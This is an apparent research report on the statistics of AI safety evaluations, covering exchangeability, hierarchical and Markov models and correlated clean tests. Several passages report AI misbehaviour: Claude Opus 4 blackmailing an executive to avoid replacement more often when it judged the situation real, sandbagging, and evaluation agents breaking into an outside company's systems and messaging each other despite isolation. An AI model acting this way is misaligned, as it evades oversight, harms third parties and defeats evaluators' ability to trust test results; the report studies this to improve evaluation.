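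Another *HiBayES* example uses 11,650 runs of four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten runs for each combination of model, settings and task. On most tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, much as the trigger model either always or never violates on a given prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that a Beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model. An evaluator who treated all 11,650 runs as independent would greatly overestimate how much evidence they provide about other tasks.

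*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, also presented at ICML in 2026, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. The methods that ignored the groups could show false differences between AI models. Resampling whole groups avoided this, but its estimates shifted as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning improves performance were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data.

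### When only one group is tested

Evaluators usually test a system to predict how it will behave in deployment. Test trials and deployment trials then form two groups, and only the test group has results before release.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that, with probability 0.9, the system has the same violation rate in both settings, and has a uniform prior over that rate. With probability 0.1 the rates are unrelated, and the evaluator gives each its own uniform prior. After n clean tests, the probability of a violation in the first deployment trial is

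0.9 × 1/(n + 2) + 0.1 × 1/2.

The first term is Laplace's rule, weighted by the probability that the tests are relevant. The second term covers the case where the tests are irrelevant, so the deployment rate keeps its prior mean of one half. The sum is 0.059 after 100 clean tests and 0.050 after 10,000.

No number of clean tests can bring this figure below 0.05, because the tests don't change the 0.9 probability that deployment shares the test rate. The test rate has a uniform prior whether or not deployment shares it, so n clean tests have probability 1/(n + 1) in both cases. Any other test record, including one with violations, is also equally probable in both cases and so leaves the 0.9 unchanged.

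Deployment trials do change the probability that testing and deployment share a violation rate. After 10,000 clean tests, one clean deployment trial raises that probability from 0.9 to about 0.947 and lowers the predicted violation rate from 0.050 to 0.018. Ten clean deployment trials lower the predicted rate to about 0.0009. If the first deployment trial is a violation, the evaluator becomes almost certain that the rates are unrelated, and the predicted probability of a violation on the next trial rises to 0.67.

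The floor of 0.05 is the probability that the rates are unrelated multiplied by the average deployment rate in that case. An evaluator can lower the floor before deployment by finding evidence that testing and use are alike, for example by copying real prompts and tools into the test. Independent reasons to expect few violations in use would also lower it. If the average deployment rate in the unrelated case were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the floor would be 0.001.

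### Models that recognise a test

The two rates might differ partly because a model can sometimes detect when someone is testing it. Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They told it to consider whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

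This is evidence that a model's behaviour can vary with whether it takes a situation for a test, but it does not show how much the belief matters. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the belief at random, so something else in the model's reasoning may have affected both the statement and the behaviour. Every run was also a test, so neither figure measures how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Still, an evaluator who pooled the runs would get an average that depends on how often the model recognised the test, and the model may take a situation for a test much less often in ordinary use.

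Tests can also provoke violations that would not occur otherwise. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent doing ordinary work for a customer may have no scorer to investigate.

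Clean tests can make it more credible that the system recognises tests. Suppose a second evaluator also gives a probability of 0.9 to a shared rate with a uniform prior, and gives the remaining 0.1 to the system recognising every test and never violating in one, whatever it does in use. Clean tests are more probable if the system recognises them than if it doesn't, so they raise that 0.1.

| Clean tests | First deployment trial, if any difference is unrelated to the tests | First deployment trial, if the system may recognise tests |
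|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.179 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.460 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

For the second evaluator, the first few clean tests lower the probability of a violation in deployment, but after about five, each further clean test raises it. This result depends on the uniform prior for the shared rate, which makes a long clean record unlikely if the rate is shared. If the evaluator also gave a shared rate an even chance of being exactly 0, the probability of a violation in deployment would settle at about 0.09. In both cases, more tests of the same kind cannot remove the evaluator's suspicion.

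Luettgau and colleagues note that a hierarchical model can include the effect of testing conditions, such as whether an AI system is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). We can't estimate that effect if every trial is recognisably a test, because we then have no results from other conditions to compare.

### Runs that share an environment

The environment agents run in can also create groups of trials. In the July 2026 evaluation, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged messages. If one agent discovers a way around a restriction and tells the others, a violation becomes more likely in every run whose agent can read the message. The outcomes of those runs are then correlated, and an evaluator who treated them as independent trials would count the same discovery many times.

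Runs that share an environment belong in one group with a single θ. That θ depends on what happened in the environment, including whether any agent made a discovery and shared it. To learn how often violations occur across environments, the evaluator needs results from several environments.

If any two of n runs in a shared environment have correlation ρ, the overdispersion formula gives the variance of their average violation rate as 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance for independent runs. The n runs therefore estimate the average rate across environments as precisely as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent runs, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs in one environment are equivalent to about 10 independent runs. Divided equally among 100 separate environments, the same 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 526.

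A record without violations can mislead in the same way. A thousand agents may complete their tasks in one shared environment without breaking a restriction because none of them happened to find the way around it. In another environment, one agent might find it early and hundreds might use it.

A shared file store, a common user account or a cached web page can link agents' runs even if the agents send each other no messages. So can the overloaded machines and leftover git histories that Anthropic described. Before counting trials, an evaluator should therefore check network and file logs to find out which runs could affect each other, rather than rely on the intended design. The order of events within a connected group may also matter, because an agent can read only the messages that others have already posted.

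## When does the order of trials matter?

Order matters when something carries over from one trial to the next. A model that has just complied with a harmful request has its answer in its context, which may make it more likely to comply again. An evaluator who expects this finds the record 00110 (where 1 is a violation) more probable than 01010, because its two violations are consecutive. These beliefs are not exchangeable, since exchangeability would require records with the same number of violations to be equally probable. They may still have a weaker symmetry, under which the evaluator learns by counting transitions between outcomes instead of counting outcomes.

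### Markov exchangeability

A sequence is Markov exchangeable if any two records with the same first outcome and the same number of each transition are equally probable. Binary outcomes have four possible transitions.

| Record | Clean to clean | Clean to violation | Violation to violation | Violation to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01010 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

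Full exchangeability requires all three records to be equally probable, because each contains two violations. Markov exchangeability requires this only of 00110 and 01100. Evaluator C assigns a probability of 0.65 to a violation after a violation and 0.15 to a violation after a clean trial, which satisfies Markov exchangeability but not full exchangeability. C gives the first two records a probability of about 0.020 each, and the third about 0.002.

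Records with the same first outcome and the same number of each transition always contain the same number of violations, so every exchangeable sequence is also Markov exchangeable. *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) calls Markov exchangeability "partial exchangeability". This report uses "Markov exchangeability" to avoid confusion with de Finetti's partial exchangeability, which applies to trials in different groups.

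### Mixtures of Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. A chain with binary outcomes has two rates, the probability θ₀ of a violation after a clean trial and the probability θ₁ of a violation after another violation. C is certain that θ₀ is 0.15 and θ₁ is 0.65, but most evaluators would be unsure of both.

Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. A process is recurrent if, with probability 1, it keeps returning to its first outcome without end. Given the first outcome, the probability of the rest of the record is then

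∫ θ₀^a (1 − θ₀)^b θ₁^c (1 − θ₁)^d dμ(θ₀, θ₁),

where *a* counts the transitions from clean to violation, *b* from clean to clean, *c* from violation to violation and *d* from violation to clean. The joint distribution μ is the prior over the two rates. If the evaluator is certain that θ₀ and θ₁ are equal, the formula reduces to de Finetti's.

The proof cuts the record each time the process returns to its first outcome. For example, 0110010 becomes the blocks 011, 0 and 01, followed by a last block that has only begun. Swapping two complete blocks changes none of the transition counts, so the blocks are exchangeable. Recurrence guarantees that there are infinitely many of them. By de Finetti's theorem, the blocks are therefore independent and identically distributed, given some latent distribution. *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) explains the last step, which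 is that a Markov exchangeable sequence with independent and identically distributed blocks must be a Markov chain.

Di Cecco describes a simpler approach that De Finetti had suggested, which was to group the trials by the outcome just before them and judge the order within each group uninformative. This is equivalent to Markov exchangeability for recurrent processes, but not for finite records. In 00110, the outcomes that follow clean trials are 0 and 1, and those that follow violations are 1 and 0. If we reverse the second group, the record stops after 0010, because the next outcome has to come from the first group, which has none left. This can't happen in an endless recurrent sequence, because the groups never run out of outcomes.

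Real sessions are finite, so the exact theorem is an idealisation here too. In *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, Zaman (1986) proved an approximate version for finite Markov exchangeable sequences that are also stationary, meaning that a stretch of trials has the same probabilities wherever it begins. The first k trials of such a sequence are nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

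### One Beta prior for each previous outcome

The easiest way to learn the two rates is to give each its own independent Beta prior. If the last trial was clean, the evaluator looks only at what followed earlier clean trials:

P(violation after a clean trial) = (a₀ + number of violations after clean trials) / (a₀ + b₀ + number of transitions from clean trials).

The rule after a violation has the same form but uses the prior Beta(a₁, b₁) and the transitions from violations. Fortini and Petrone describe an equivalent procedure with urns. In the binary case, each outcome has its own urn of balls marked "clean" and "violation". The evaluator draws a ball from the urn for the current outcome, returns it with another of the same kind, and moves to the urn for the outcome just drawn.

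Suppose a model receives 20 harmful requests in one conversation. It refuses the first eight, complies with the next six and refuses the last six. Of the 13 refusals that are followed by another request, one is followed by compliance. Of the six compliant answers, five are followed by compliance. With uniform priors, the probability that the model complies with the next request is 2/15, or about 0.13, after a refusal and 6/8, or 0.75, after compliance. An evaluator who treated all 20 answers as exchangeable would predict 7/22, or about 0.32, in both cases.

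The data can contain much more evidence about one of the two rates than the other. After 300 clean trials in a row, the predicted violation rate after a clean trial is 1/301. But no trial has followed a violation, so the predicted rate after a violation is still the prior value of 0.5. The clean record is evidence that violations rarely start, but it provides no evidence about how long they last once they do.

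Independent priors also make the evaluator treat θ₀ and θ₁ as unrelated. As with the English and Swahili runs, a joint prior can link the two rates or give some probability to their being equal, in which case order doesn't matter.

### An agent that goes wrong at step 5

Suppose an agent always completes four clean steps and then violates at step 5 and every later step, perhaps because it overwrites the file that contains its instructions. Its first ten steps are always 0000111111, with three transitions from clean to clean, one from clean to violation and five from violation to violation.

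The agent never goes from a violation back to a clean step, so all the clean steps come first, and no other record that starts with a clean step has these counts. Markov exchangeability only requires records with the same first outcome and the same counts to be equally probable. There are no other such records here, so the sequence is Markov exchangeable.

But it is not a mixture of Markov chains. In a chain that starts clean, the probability that the first violation comes at step 5 is (1 − θ₀)³θ₀, which reaches its maximum of 27/256, or about 0.105, when θ₀ is ¼. No average over chains can exceed that figure, but the agent's first violation comes at step 5 every time. A Markov chain cannot reproduce this because its next outcome doesn't depend on how many clean steps have passed.

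Diaconis and Freedman's theorem avoids the problem by requiring recurrence, which this agent lacks because it starts clean and never returns to clean behaviour. Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024) report in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* that de Finetti wrongly suggested a version without that requirement. Their counterexample is a process that visits the states 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on, and never returns to a state it has left.

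Halberstam and Hutchcroft also classify the Markov exchangeable processes that are not recurrent, which settles a conjecture from the 1980 paper. For binary outcomes, every Markov exchangeable sequence is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains and sequences in which the system produces one outcome a fixed number of times and then switches permanently to the other.

An evaluator whose beliefs are Markov exchangeable can still expect a permanent breakdown at any time. Someone certain that it comes at step 500 learns nothing from 499 clean steps. An evaluator with Beta priors is instead certain from the start that every run of violations will eventually end, because a Beta prior gives zero probability to θ₁ being exactly 1.

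### Resets make the session the trial

Full resets make the process recurrent, which it was not before, because each one returns the agent to its starting state. If the evaluator resets the agent after every tenth step, the record repeats 0000111111. Each session (the steps between two resets) corresponds to one of the blocks in Diaconis and Freedman's proof. The evaluator can judge the sessions exchangeable even though the steps within them are not, and de Finetti's theorem then applies with each session as one trial.

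The evaluator can record the outcome of such a trial as the full string of ten scores, which has 1,024 possible values, or as one score for whether any violation occurred. The full string shows that the agent breaks at step 5, but the single score is simpler and lets the evaluator use the Beta rule unchanged.

Treating the steps of a session as the trials gives bad predictions. If the first step of every ten-step session is clean but 60 per cent of all steps contain violations, an evaluator who pools the steps will wrongly predict a 60 per cent chance that the next session begins with a violation. The evaluator would also overstate the amount of evidence, as with runs that share an environment, because the 1,000 steps from 100 sessions may provide only 100 separate observations.

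The evaluator has to test long sessions to predict how the agent behaves in them. Suppose the agent commits a violation in every session that lasts five steps or more, but the evaluator runs 300 sessions of only four steps each. All 1,200 steps are clean, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/302 that the next four-step session will contain a violation.

To reset a chatbot without tools or stored memory, the evaluator only needs to clear the context. For an agent, the evaluator must also restore files, databases, user accounts and anything else an earlier session could have changed, such as a project's git history. Salako and Zhao (2022) reason similarly about ordinary software in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They consider independence reasonable when a system rarely has to act and its state and surroundings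 effectively reset between those occasions.

### Conversations, memory and long tasks

Three common kinds of AI trial need more than a count of violations. The simplest is a conversation in which every turn is a trial. Each answer stays in the context and influences the next, so the evaluator should at least count the outcomes that follow refusals separately from those that follow violations.

The last outcome may not summarise the context well enough. A model that has complied five times in a row may behave differently from one that has complied once. Markov exchangeability can allow for this if the state is the last two or three outcomes. But the number of rates to learn doubles with each outcome added, from two for one previous outcome to 1,024 for ten. At the extreme, where the state is the entire context, no state occurs twice in a session as long as the context keeps growing. There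 is then no recurrence, and the evaluator can only learn from further sessions.

Agents with persistent memory, such as the office agent with its file of notes, also carry information across sessions. Erasing the notes between tasks would restore exchangeability, but it would test a different system from the one customers will use. A better test starts several copies of the agent with the same empty memory, gives each a long series of tasks, and treats the whole history of one copy as one trial. This requires many more tasks, because forty tasks by one copy yield a single trial instead of forty.

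In a long task, the probability of a violation may depend on the stage. A coding agent might have no chance to leak a password until it publishes its program at the end. Records with late violations are then more likely than records with early ones, even if they have the same transition counts, so Markov exchangeability fails. The evaluator can treat each stage as a separate group or score the complete task.

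### States that the evaluator can't see

A system may also move between states that don't show up directly in the outcomes. Suppose an agent has a normal mode, in which it never violates, and a faulty mode, in which it violates half the time. It starts in either mode with equal probability and stays in its current mode from one trial to the next with probability 0.9.

The records 01010000 and 01000010 have the same first outcome and the same transition counts, so a Markov exchangeable evaluator must assign them the same probability. For this agent, the first has probability 0.0054 and the second 0.0023. Two violations close together could easily come from one spell in the faulty mode. When four clean trials separate them, the agent must either have stayed in the faulty mode and behaved well by chance or have left it and come back.

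Statisticians call this arrangement a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved Markov chain generates the observations. *A reversible infinite HMM using normalised random measures* (Palla, Knowles and Ghahramani, 2014) applies one to biological data, including ion channel recordings. In that model, the hidden states form a Markov exchangeable sequence, which the evaluator has to infer from the observations.

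If an agent picks a hidden mode at the start of the session and never changes it, its outcomes are still exchangeable, and the mode determines θ. The symmetry fails when the hidden state can change during the session and the outcomes reveal it only partly. Sometimes the evaluator can recover the state from other records. For example, an agent's notes may show when it discovered a workaround, and the evaluator can then count transitions between states defined by both the notes and the outcomes.

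### When the model changes

An update to the weights, the system prompt or the tools can break even Markov exchangeability. Suppose five trials are independent, but a developer updates the model after the third and the violation rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If 1 marks a violation, the records 01000 and 00010 have the same transition counts, but the first has probability 0.123 and the second 0.010, because a violation is much more likely before the update.

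An evaluator who knows the date of the update can treat the trials before and after it as two groups with different rates. An update that the provider doesn't announce is harder to handle, because the evaluator then needs a prior over when changes happen and how large they are, as well as a prior over the rates. A sudden change in the results would be evidence of an update, but a small change in the rate of a rare violation could go unnoticed for thousands of trials.

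A system that changes continually, for instance by training on its users' conversations, may have no stable rate to estimate. Engineers meet a similar problem with software whose faults they find and fix over time. Salako and Zhao mention a large family of models for such software, called software reliability growth models, which allow the failure rate to fall as repairs accumulate. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so a forecast of steady improvement depends on an assumption about the quality of the repairs.

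### A thousand clean trials from an unreliable system

When trials are dependent, a record with no violations can provide almost no evidence about the long-run violation rate. Salako and Zhao study this with Klotz's (1973) Markov chain model. Its two parameters are x, the probability that any given trial is a violation, and λ (θ₁ in the earlier notation), the probability that a trial is a violation given that the previous one was.

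The model is stationary, so x must be the same at every trial. A violation can follow either a violation or a clean trial, which gives x = λx + θ₀(1 − x). Solving for θ₀ gives

θ₀ = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

The probability that n trials are all clean is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. Violations cluster if λ is greater than x, and tend to be isolated if λ is less than x. The correlation between one trial and the next is (λ − x)/(1 − x).

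If x is 0.1 and λ is 0.999, the system violates in 10 per cent of trials in the long run, yet it completes 1,000 trials without a violation with probability 0.9 × 0.999889⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.81. If the trials were independent, that probability would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The system alternates between clean stretches averaging 9,000 trials and runs of violations averaging 1,000, so a test of 1,000 trials will most likely fall within a single clean stretch.

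Splitting the same 1,000 trials across separate sessions makes the test much more informative. The table assumes that each session starts afresh and that its first trial has a 0.1 probability of being a violation.

| Sessions | Trials in each | Probability that all 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

That assumption matters because if a reset always put the system into a clean stretch, short sessions would be even less likely to reveal the problem than one long session. The evaluator would see violations only in the rare sessions where a clean stretch ended, and would need sessions of several thousand trials to find out how often violations occur in extended use.

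### How clean tests can lower confidence

Evaluators rarely know x or λ, and few could defend an exact joint prior over both. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The evaluator states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs but least supports the claim that the system is reliable enough. This gives a lower limit on the evaluator's confidence in that claim.

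Their 2022 paper requires a complete prior for x, but for dependence it requires only the probability that successive tests are positively correlated and the probability that they are negatively correlated. The claim to be tested is that x is at most 10⁻⁴. This was the target for the hardwired backup in the assessment of the safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based primary system had a less demanding target of 10⁻³.

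Salako and Zhao tried three Beta priors for x, all with a mean of 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the claim had a probability of 0.60, 0.63 or 0.83, depending on the prior. With all three priors, the assessor gave probability 0.05 each to positive and negative correlation. At first, the lower limit on confidence stayed close to the confidence of an assessor who assumed independence. As clean tests accumulated, that assessor's confidence approached certainty, while the lower limit peaked and then fell towards zero. The fall came later under the prior that gave the claim a probability of 0.83.

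The doubt about negative correlation had no visible effect, because a system whose outcomes tend to alternate is unlikely to produce a long run of clean tests. Positive correlation causes the fall. At λ = 1, the system always repeats its first outcome, so a clean record of any length has probability 1 − x. For a system with a low failure rate and independent tests, a clean record of n tests has probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so perfect correlation eventually explains the record better.

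The follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao (2023), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, replaces the complete prior for x with the assessor's probability that the system meets some stricter engineering goal. In one example, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that x is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for this example, with a 5 per cent probability of positive correlation.

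| Clean tests | Lowest confidence, assuming independence | Lowest confidence, allowing for positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 300,000 | almost 100% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.07% |

These lower limits come from extreme priors. In the last column, the prior puts all of the 5 per cent on perfect correlation, with a failure rate just above the target. An assessor with any reason to think perfect correlation impossible could rule out that prior. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors should look for such reasons before they begin testing, because more clean tests will not provide them.

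The falling confidence is about x, which can be much higher than the chance that the next test fails. If λ is 1 and the first test was clean, every later test in the series will be clean too. After a million clean tests, the pessimistic assessor in the last column therefore gives the next test a failure probability of only about 7 in a billion, far below the target of 1 in 10,000, even though the same assessor is almost certain that x misses the target. At λ = 1, x is the probability that a fresh start goes wrong, and an unbroken series contains only one start. The assessor should worry if deployment will involve many new starts, and much less if it will continue the series.

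Under Salako and Zhao's pessimistic explanations, a system may have a long record with no observed failures because the test cases were all easy or because the procedure for detecting failures missed them. In either case, the record could continue indefinitely without showing how the system performs elsewhere.

### Nuclear protection and self-driving cars

Salako and Zhao find that clean tests cannot undermine confidence if the system might be free of faults. They argue that the software in a nuclear reactor's protection system may be simple enough to have none. In their example, the assessor is 70 per cent confident before testing that the system is faultless. A faultless system is certain to pass every test, so a clean record is at least as probable with a faultless system as with perfectly correlated tests. With a 5 per cent probability of positive correlation, the lower limit on confidence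 rises from 70 per cent to at most about 93 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is the probability that the system has faults and its tests are perfectly correlated, and no number of clean tests can distinguish such a system from a faultless one.

Whether the system could be faultless makes a large difference to what an assessor can claim. After 100,000 independent tests without a failure, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the system may be faultless, or below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if its failure rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns even a 0.35 per cent probability to the tests being positively correlated, the second limit rises to at least 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

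Salako and Zhao do not expect perfection from autonomous vehicles, because the vehicles rely on machine learning for a complex task. Each mile is a trial, and a failure is a fatal event. The claim is that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, about the average for human drivers in the United States, and the engineering goal is 10⁻¹⁰. Correlation between miles is plausible, since a sudden change in driving conditions might cause a series of mistakes. As a fleet drives many millions of miles without a fatality, the lower limit on confidence in the claim again rises and then falls.

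A few failures can prevent the fall. Perfect correlation cannot produce both failures and successes, so one isolated failure rules it out. If a very long run of clean miles follows, the lower limit on confidence can approach certainty. In the short term, though, each failure greatly increases the number of clean miles needed to reach a given level of confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor's initial confidence in the engineering goal was too low compared with the probability of correlation, the lower limit can stay at zero however many clean miles follow.

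Language models are more like the vehicles than the reactor software, since few people would assign much prior probability to a general-purpose model having no faults. A filter that may block one behaviour completely is more like the reactor software.

Salako and Zhao point out that the Klotz model cannot represent software updates, or correlations that come and go at regular intervals, because it applies the same two parameters throughout. They also suggest that the probability of future operation without failure may be a better measure than x when the failure rate changes over time. To calculate that probability for an AI agent, an evaluator has to specify how many future trials it covers and whether the agent's memory and environment will carry over from the tests.

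## Is exchangeability a fact about the trials or a judgement about them?

De Finetti held that exchangeability is a judgement, which depends on what the person making it knows. Poirier describes it as a restriction, neither true nor false, on a person's beliefs about reality. Many statisticians instead treat it as a hypothesis about the process that produced the data, and have devised tests that can reject it. Both groups use the same mathematics, but they disagree about what would show that an evaluator was wrong to ignore the order of 300 trials.

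### Same trials, different information

In the earlier example, the company's server picks one of two versions at random for each request, with violation rates of 0.1 and 0.5. An outside evaluator who knows this but can't see which version answered gives every trial a violation probability of 0.3. The records 10 and 01 (where 1 is a violation) then both have probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

An engineer with access to the server log knows that the worse version answered the first request and the better version answered the second. The engineer therefore assigns 10 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 01 a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The outsider judges the two trials exchangeable and the engineer does not. Neither has made a mistake, so exchangeability is a judgement about the trials rather than a fact about them.

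The engineer will usually predict better, and the outsider would adopt the engineer's probabilities after reading the log. So a judgement of exchangeability can be well or badly informed, even if it is neither true nor false. Poirier points out that people with different priors can also share that judgement.

Poirier also quotes the claim, from a textbook by the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues, that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability". On this view, someone who rejects exchangeability must have information about the trials from outside the data, as the engineer does. This is more plausible for units with no natural order, such as a list of schools, than for trials, which happen one after another, so an evaluator who knows nothing else about a system still knows which trial came first.

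### What a record can contradict

No finite record contradicts exchangeability as such. For any record of n trials with s violations, we can assign the same probability, 1/C(n, s), to each of the C(n, s) possible orderings. This assignment is exchangeable and gives the record a positive probability. Even a record of 150 clean trials followed by 150 violations is therefore compatible with exchangeability.

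An exchangeable assignment can give a particular record of n trials with s successes a probability of at most 1/C(n, s), because all C(n, s) orderings must have equal probability and their total can't exceed 1. Some orderings can therefore be very improbable under every exchangeable assignment, and statisticians test exchangeability by looking for such orderings.

Independence is easier to contradict than exchangeability. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) considers sequences in which each number from 1 to N appears once. If N is 7, dealing the seven numbers in random order is exchangeable and always produces such a sequence. Independent draws from a single distribution would produce one with probability at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6 per cent. A shuffled pass through a seven-item benchmark also produces such a sequence, so the items are exchangeable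 but not independent.

By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable probability assignment for an infinite sequence is a mixture of assignments under which the trials are independent and identically distributed (IID). Vovk shows that a test therefore rejects the IID assumption at a given significance level if and only if it rejects exchangeability at that level.

### Twenty alternating outcomes

Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, a blog post, argues that rational beliefs about an unfamiliar sequence should not be exchangeable. His example is a sequence of 20 coin tosses that strictly alternates between heads and tails. If heads stands for a violation, the record is

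10101010101010101010.

Schwarz thinks that the next outcome is more likely to be a violation than not, because the sequence may well go on alternating. He compares it with a second record that also has ten violations:

01101011000110010110.

If two records of 20 trials each contain 10 violations but in different orders, exchangeability requires the evaluator to give both records the same probability and to make the same prediction after each. Under a uniform prior on the violation rate, the probability of a violation in trial 21 is (10 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 1/2, in both cases.

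A permutation test compares the observed order with the other possible orders. Ten violations can fall among 20 trials in 184,756 ways, and only two of these strictly alternate. If the trials are exchangeable, the probability of strict alternation, given ten violations, is 2/184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. A statistician would normally reject exchangeability on this evidence. The evaluator with the uniform prior, given the same record, still assigns probability 1/2 to a violation on the next trial.

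The two results are consistent. The test measures how unusual the order is under exchangeability, whereas the evaluator assumes exchangeability and calculates what follows from it. Under that assumption, the alternation is a coincidence and does not help predict the next trial.

### Why updating never removes the assumption

If an evaluator's beliefs are exchangeable before the trials, they remain exchangeable for all later trials, whatever the outcomes. The probability of a future record given the past record is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the past record. Reordering the future trials also reorders the whole series, so under exchangeability the numerator doesn't change. With a uniform prior on the violation rate, for example, the probability of a violation on the next trial after 2,000 alternating outcomes is 1,001/2,002, which is still 1/2.

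An evaluator who might want to abandon exchangeability later has to include the alternatives in the prior from the start. Schwarz is unsure whether an unfamiliar sequence comes from a stable chance process, a deterministic pattern or a Markov process, and he thinks any rational person's beliefs should be divided among such possibilities.

For example, an evaluator could assign a probability of 0.98 to exchangeable trials with a uniform prior on the violation rate. They could assign 0.01 to a Markov chain with an even chance of a violation in the first trial and uniform priors on the violation rates after a clean trial and after a violation. They could assign the last 0.01 to strict alternation, divided equally between the two starting outcomes. The table shows the effect of the alternating record.

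| Structure | Probability before | Probability of the record | Probability after | Violation in trial 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 0.98 | 1/3,879,876 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| Markov chain | 0.01 | 1/220 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| Strict alternation | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.991 | 1 |

The probability of a violation in trial 21, averaged over the three structures, is 0.999. After the irregular record, the same evaluator's probability is 0.501. The irregular record rules out strict alternation and is almost equally probable under the other two structures, so exchangeability remains about 98 times as credible as the Markov chain.

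Even if the evaluator had initially given strict alternation a probability of only one in a million and exchangeability the rest, the 20 outcomes would raise the probability of alternation to about 0.66. The predicted probability of a violation would then be 0.83. But if the initial probability of alternation is exactly 0, it stays at 0 whatever the outcomes.

Schwarz concedes that a mixture of structures is not exchangeable and has none of the weaker symmetries, such as Markov exchangeability. He suggests that de Finetti's theorem can still apply to part of it. If we set aside a finite list of deterministic patterns and, for the moment, the Markov possibility, the rest can be a mixture of independent trials with an unknown rate. Simple patterns should get more initial probability than complicated ones.

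Few evaluators write down a prior over patterns. They assume exchangeability, then switch to another statistical model if they notice, for example, that the results alternate. This is reasonable, but it is not Bayesian updating from the beliefs they stated. The switch suggests that those beliefs were a simplification and that the evaluators would have given alternation some probability if asked.

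The need for a broad prior also weakens a standard defence of subjective probability. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz imagines two scientists whose beliefs have radically different symmetries. One concludes that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other that it is 42 years. Bayesians usually reply that people with different priors tend to converge as they see the same data, but this requires each person to give some probability to what the other believes. An evaluator who is certain of exchangeability and one who gives alternation some probability will move further apart with every alternating outcome.

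In *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, Dawid says de Finetti influenced him enormously, but he takes seriously the general form of this worry, that a purely personal theory of probability may be no more than a branch of psychology.

### Gillies's objection

De Finetti wanted a judgement of exchangeability to replace the classical assumption that trials are objectively independent. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that this judgement is safe only if we already know that the trials are objectively independent, so we can't do without the objective notion.

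A simple game illustrates the danger. A counter starts at 0, and each turn a fair coin toss raises it by 1 on heads or lowers it by 1 on tails. The turn is blue if the counter is then 0 or above, and red if it is below 0. The coin tosses are independent, but the colours are not. In the first two turns, red followed by blue has probability 1/4, while blue followed by red is impossible, because a blue first turn leaves the counter at 1 and the second turn can lower it only to 0.

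Suppose someone who sees only the colours judges them exchangeable and starts with a uniform prior. The first 900 goes are blue and the next 100 are red, which leaves the counter at, say, −2. The observer now gives the next go a probability of 901/1,002, or about 0.90, of being blue, but it is certain to be red, because the counter can only move to −1 or −3. More data won't help, because the share of blue goes never converges in this game. The observer was certain from the start that it would, because exchangeability implies convergence.

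A subjectivist can reply that the observer made a poor judgement. Someone who has no idea how the colours arise should not be certain that their order is uninformative. If the prior had included a Markov structure, 900 blue results followed by 100 red ones would quickly favour it. To include one, the observer needs to consider that the trials might be dependent, but doesn't need to know whether they are objectively independent.

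De Finetti also thought that objective independence was the more obscure notion. In his 1974 preface, quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he says that the frequentist view requires trials to be equally probable and "stochastically independent", which he considers virtually impossible to define for individual events in frequentist terms. Exchangeability avoids the problem because it concerns only a person's probabilities for observable outcomes.

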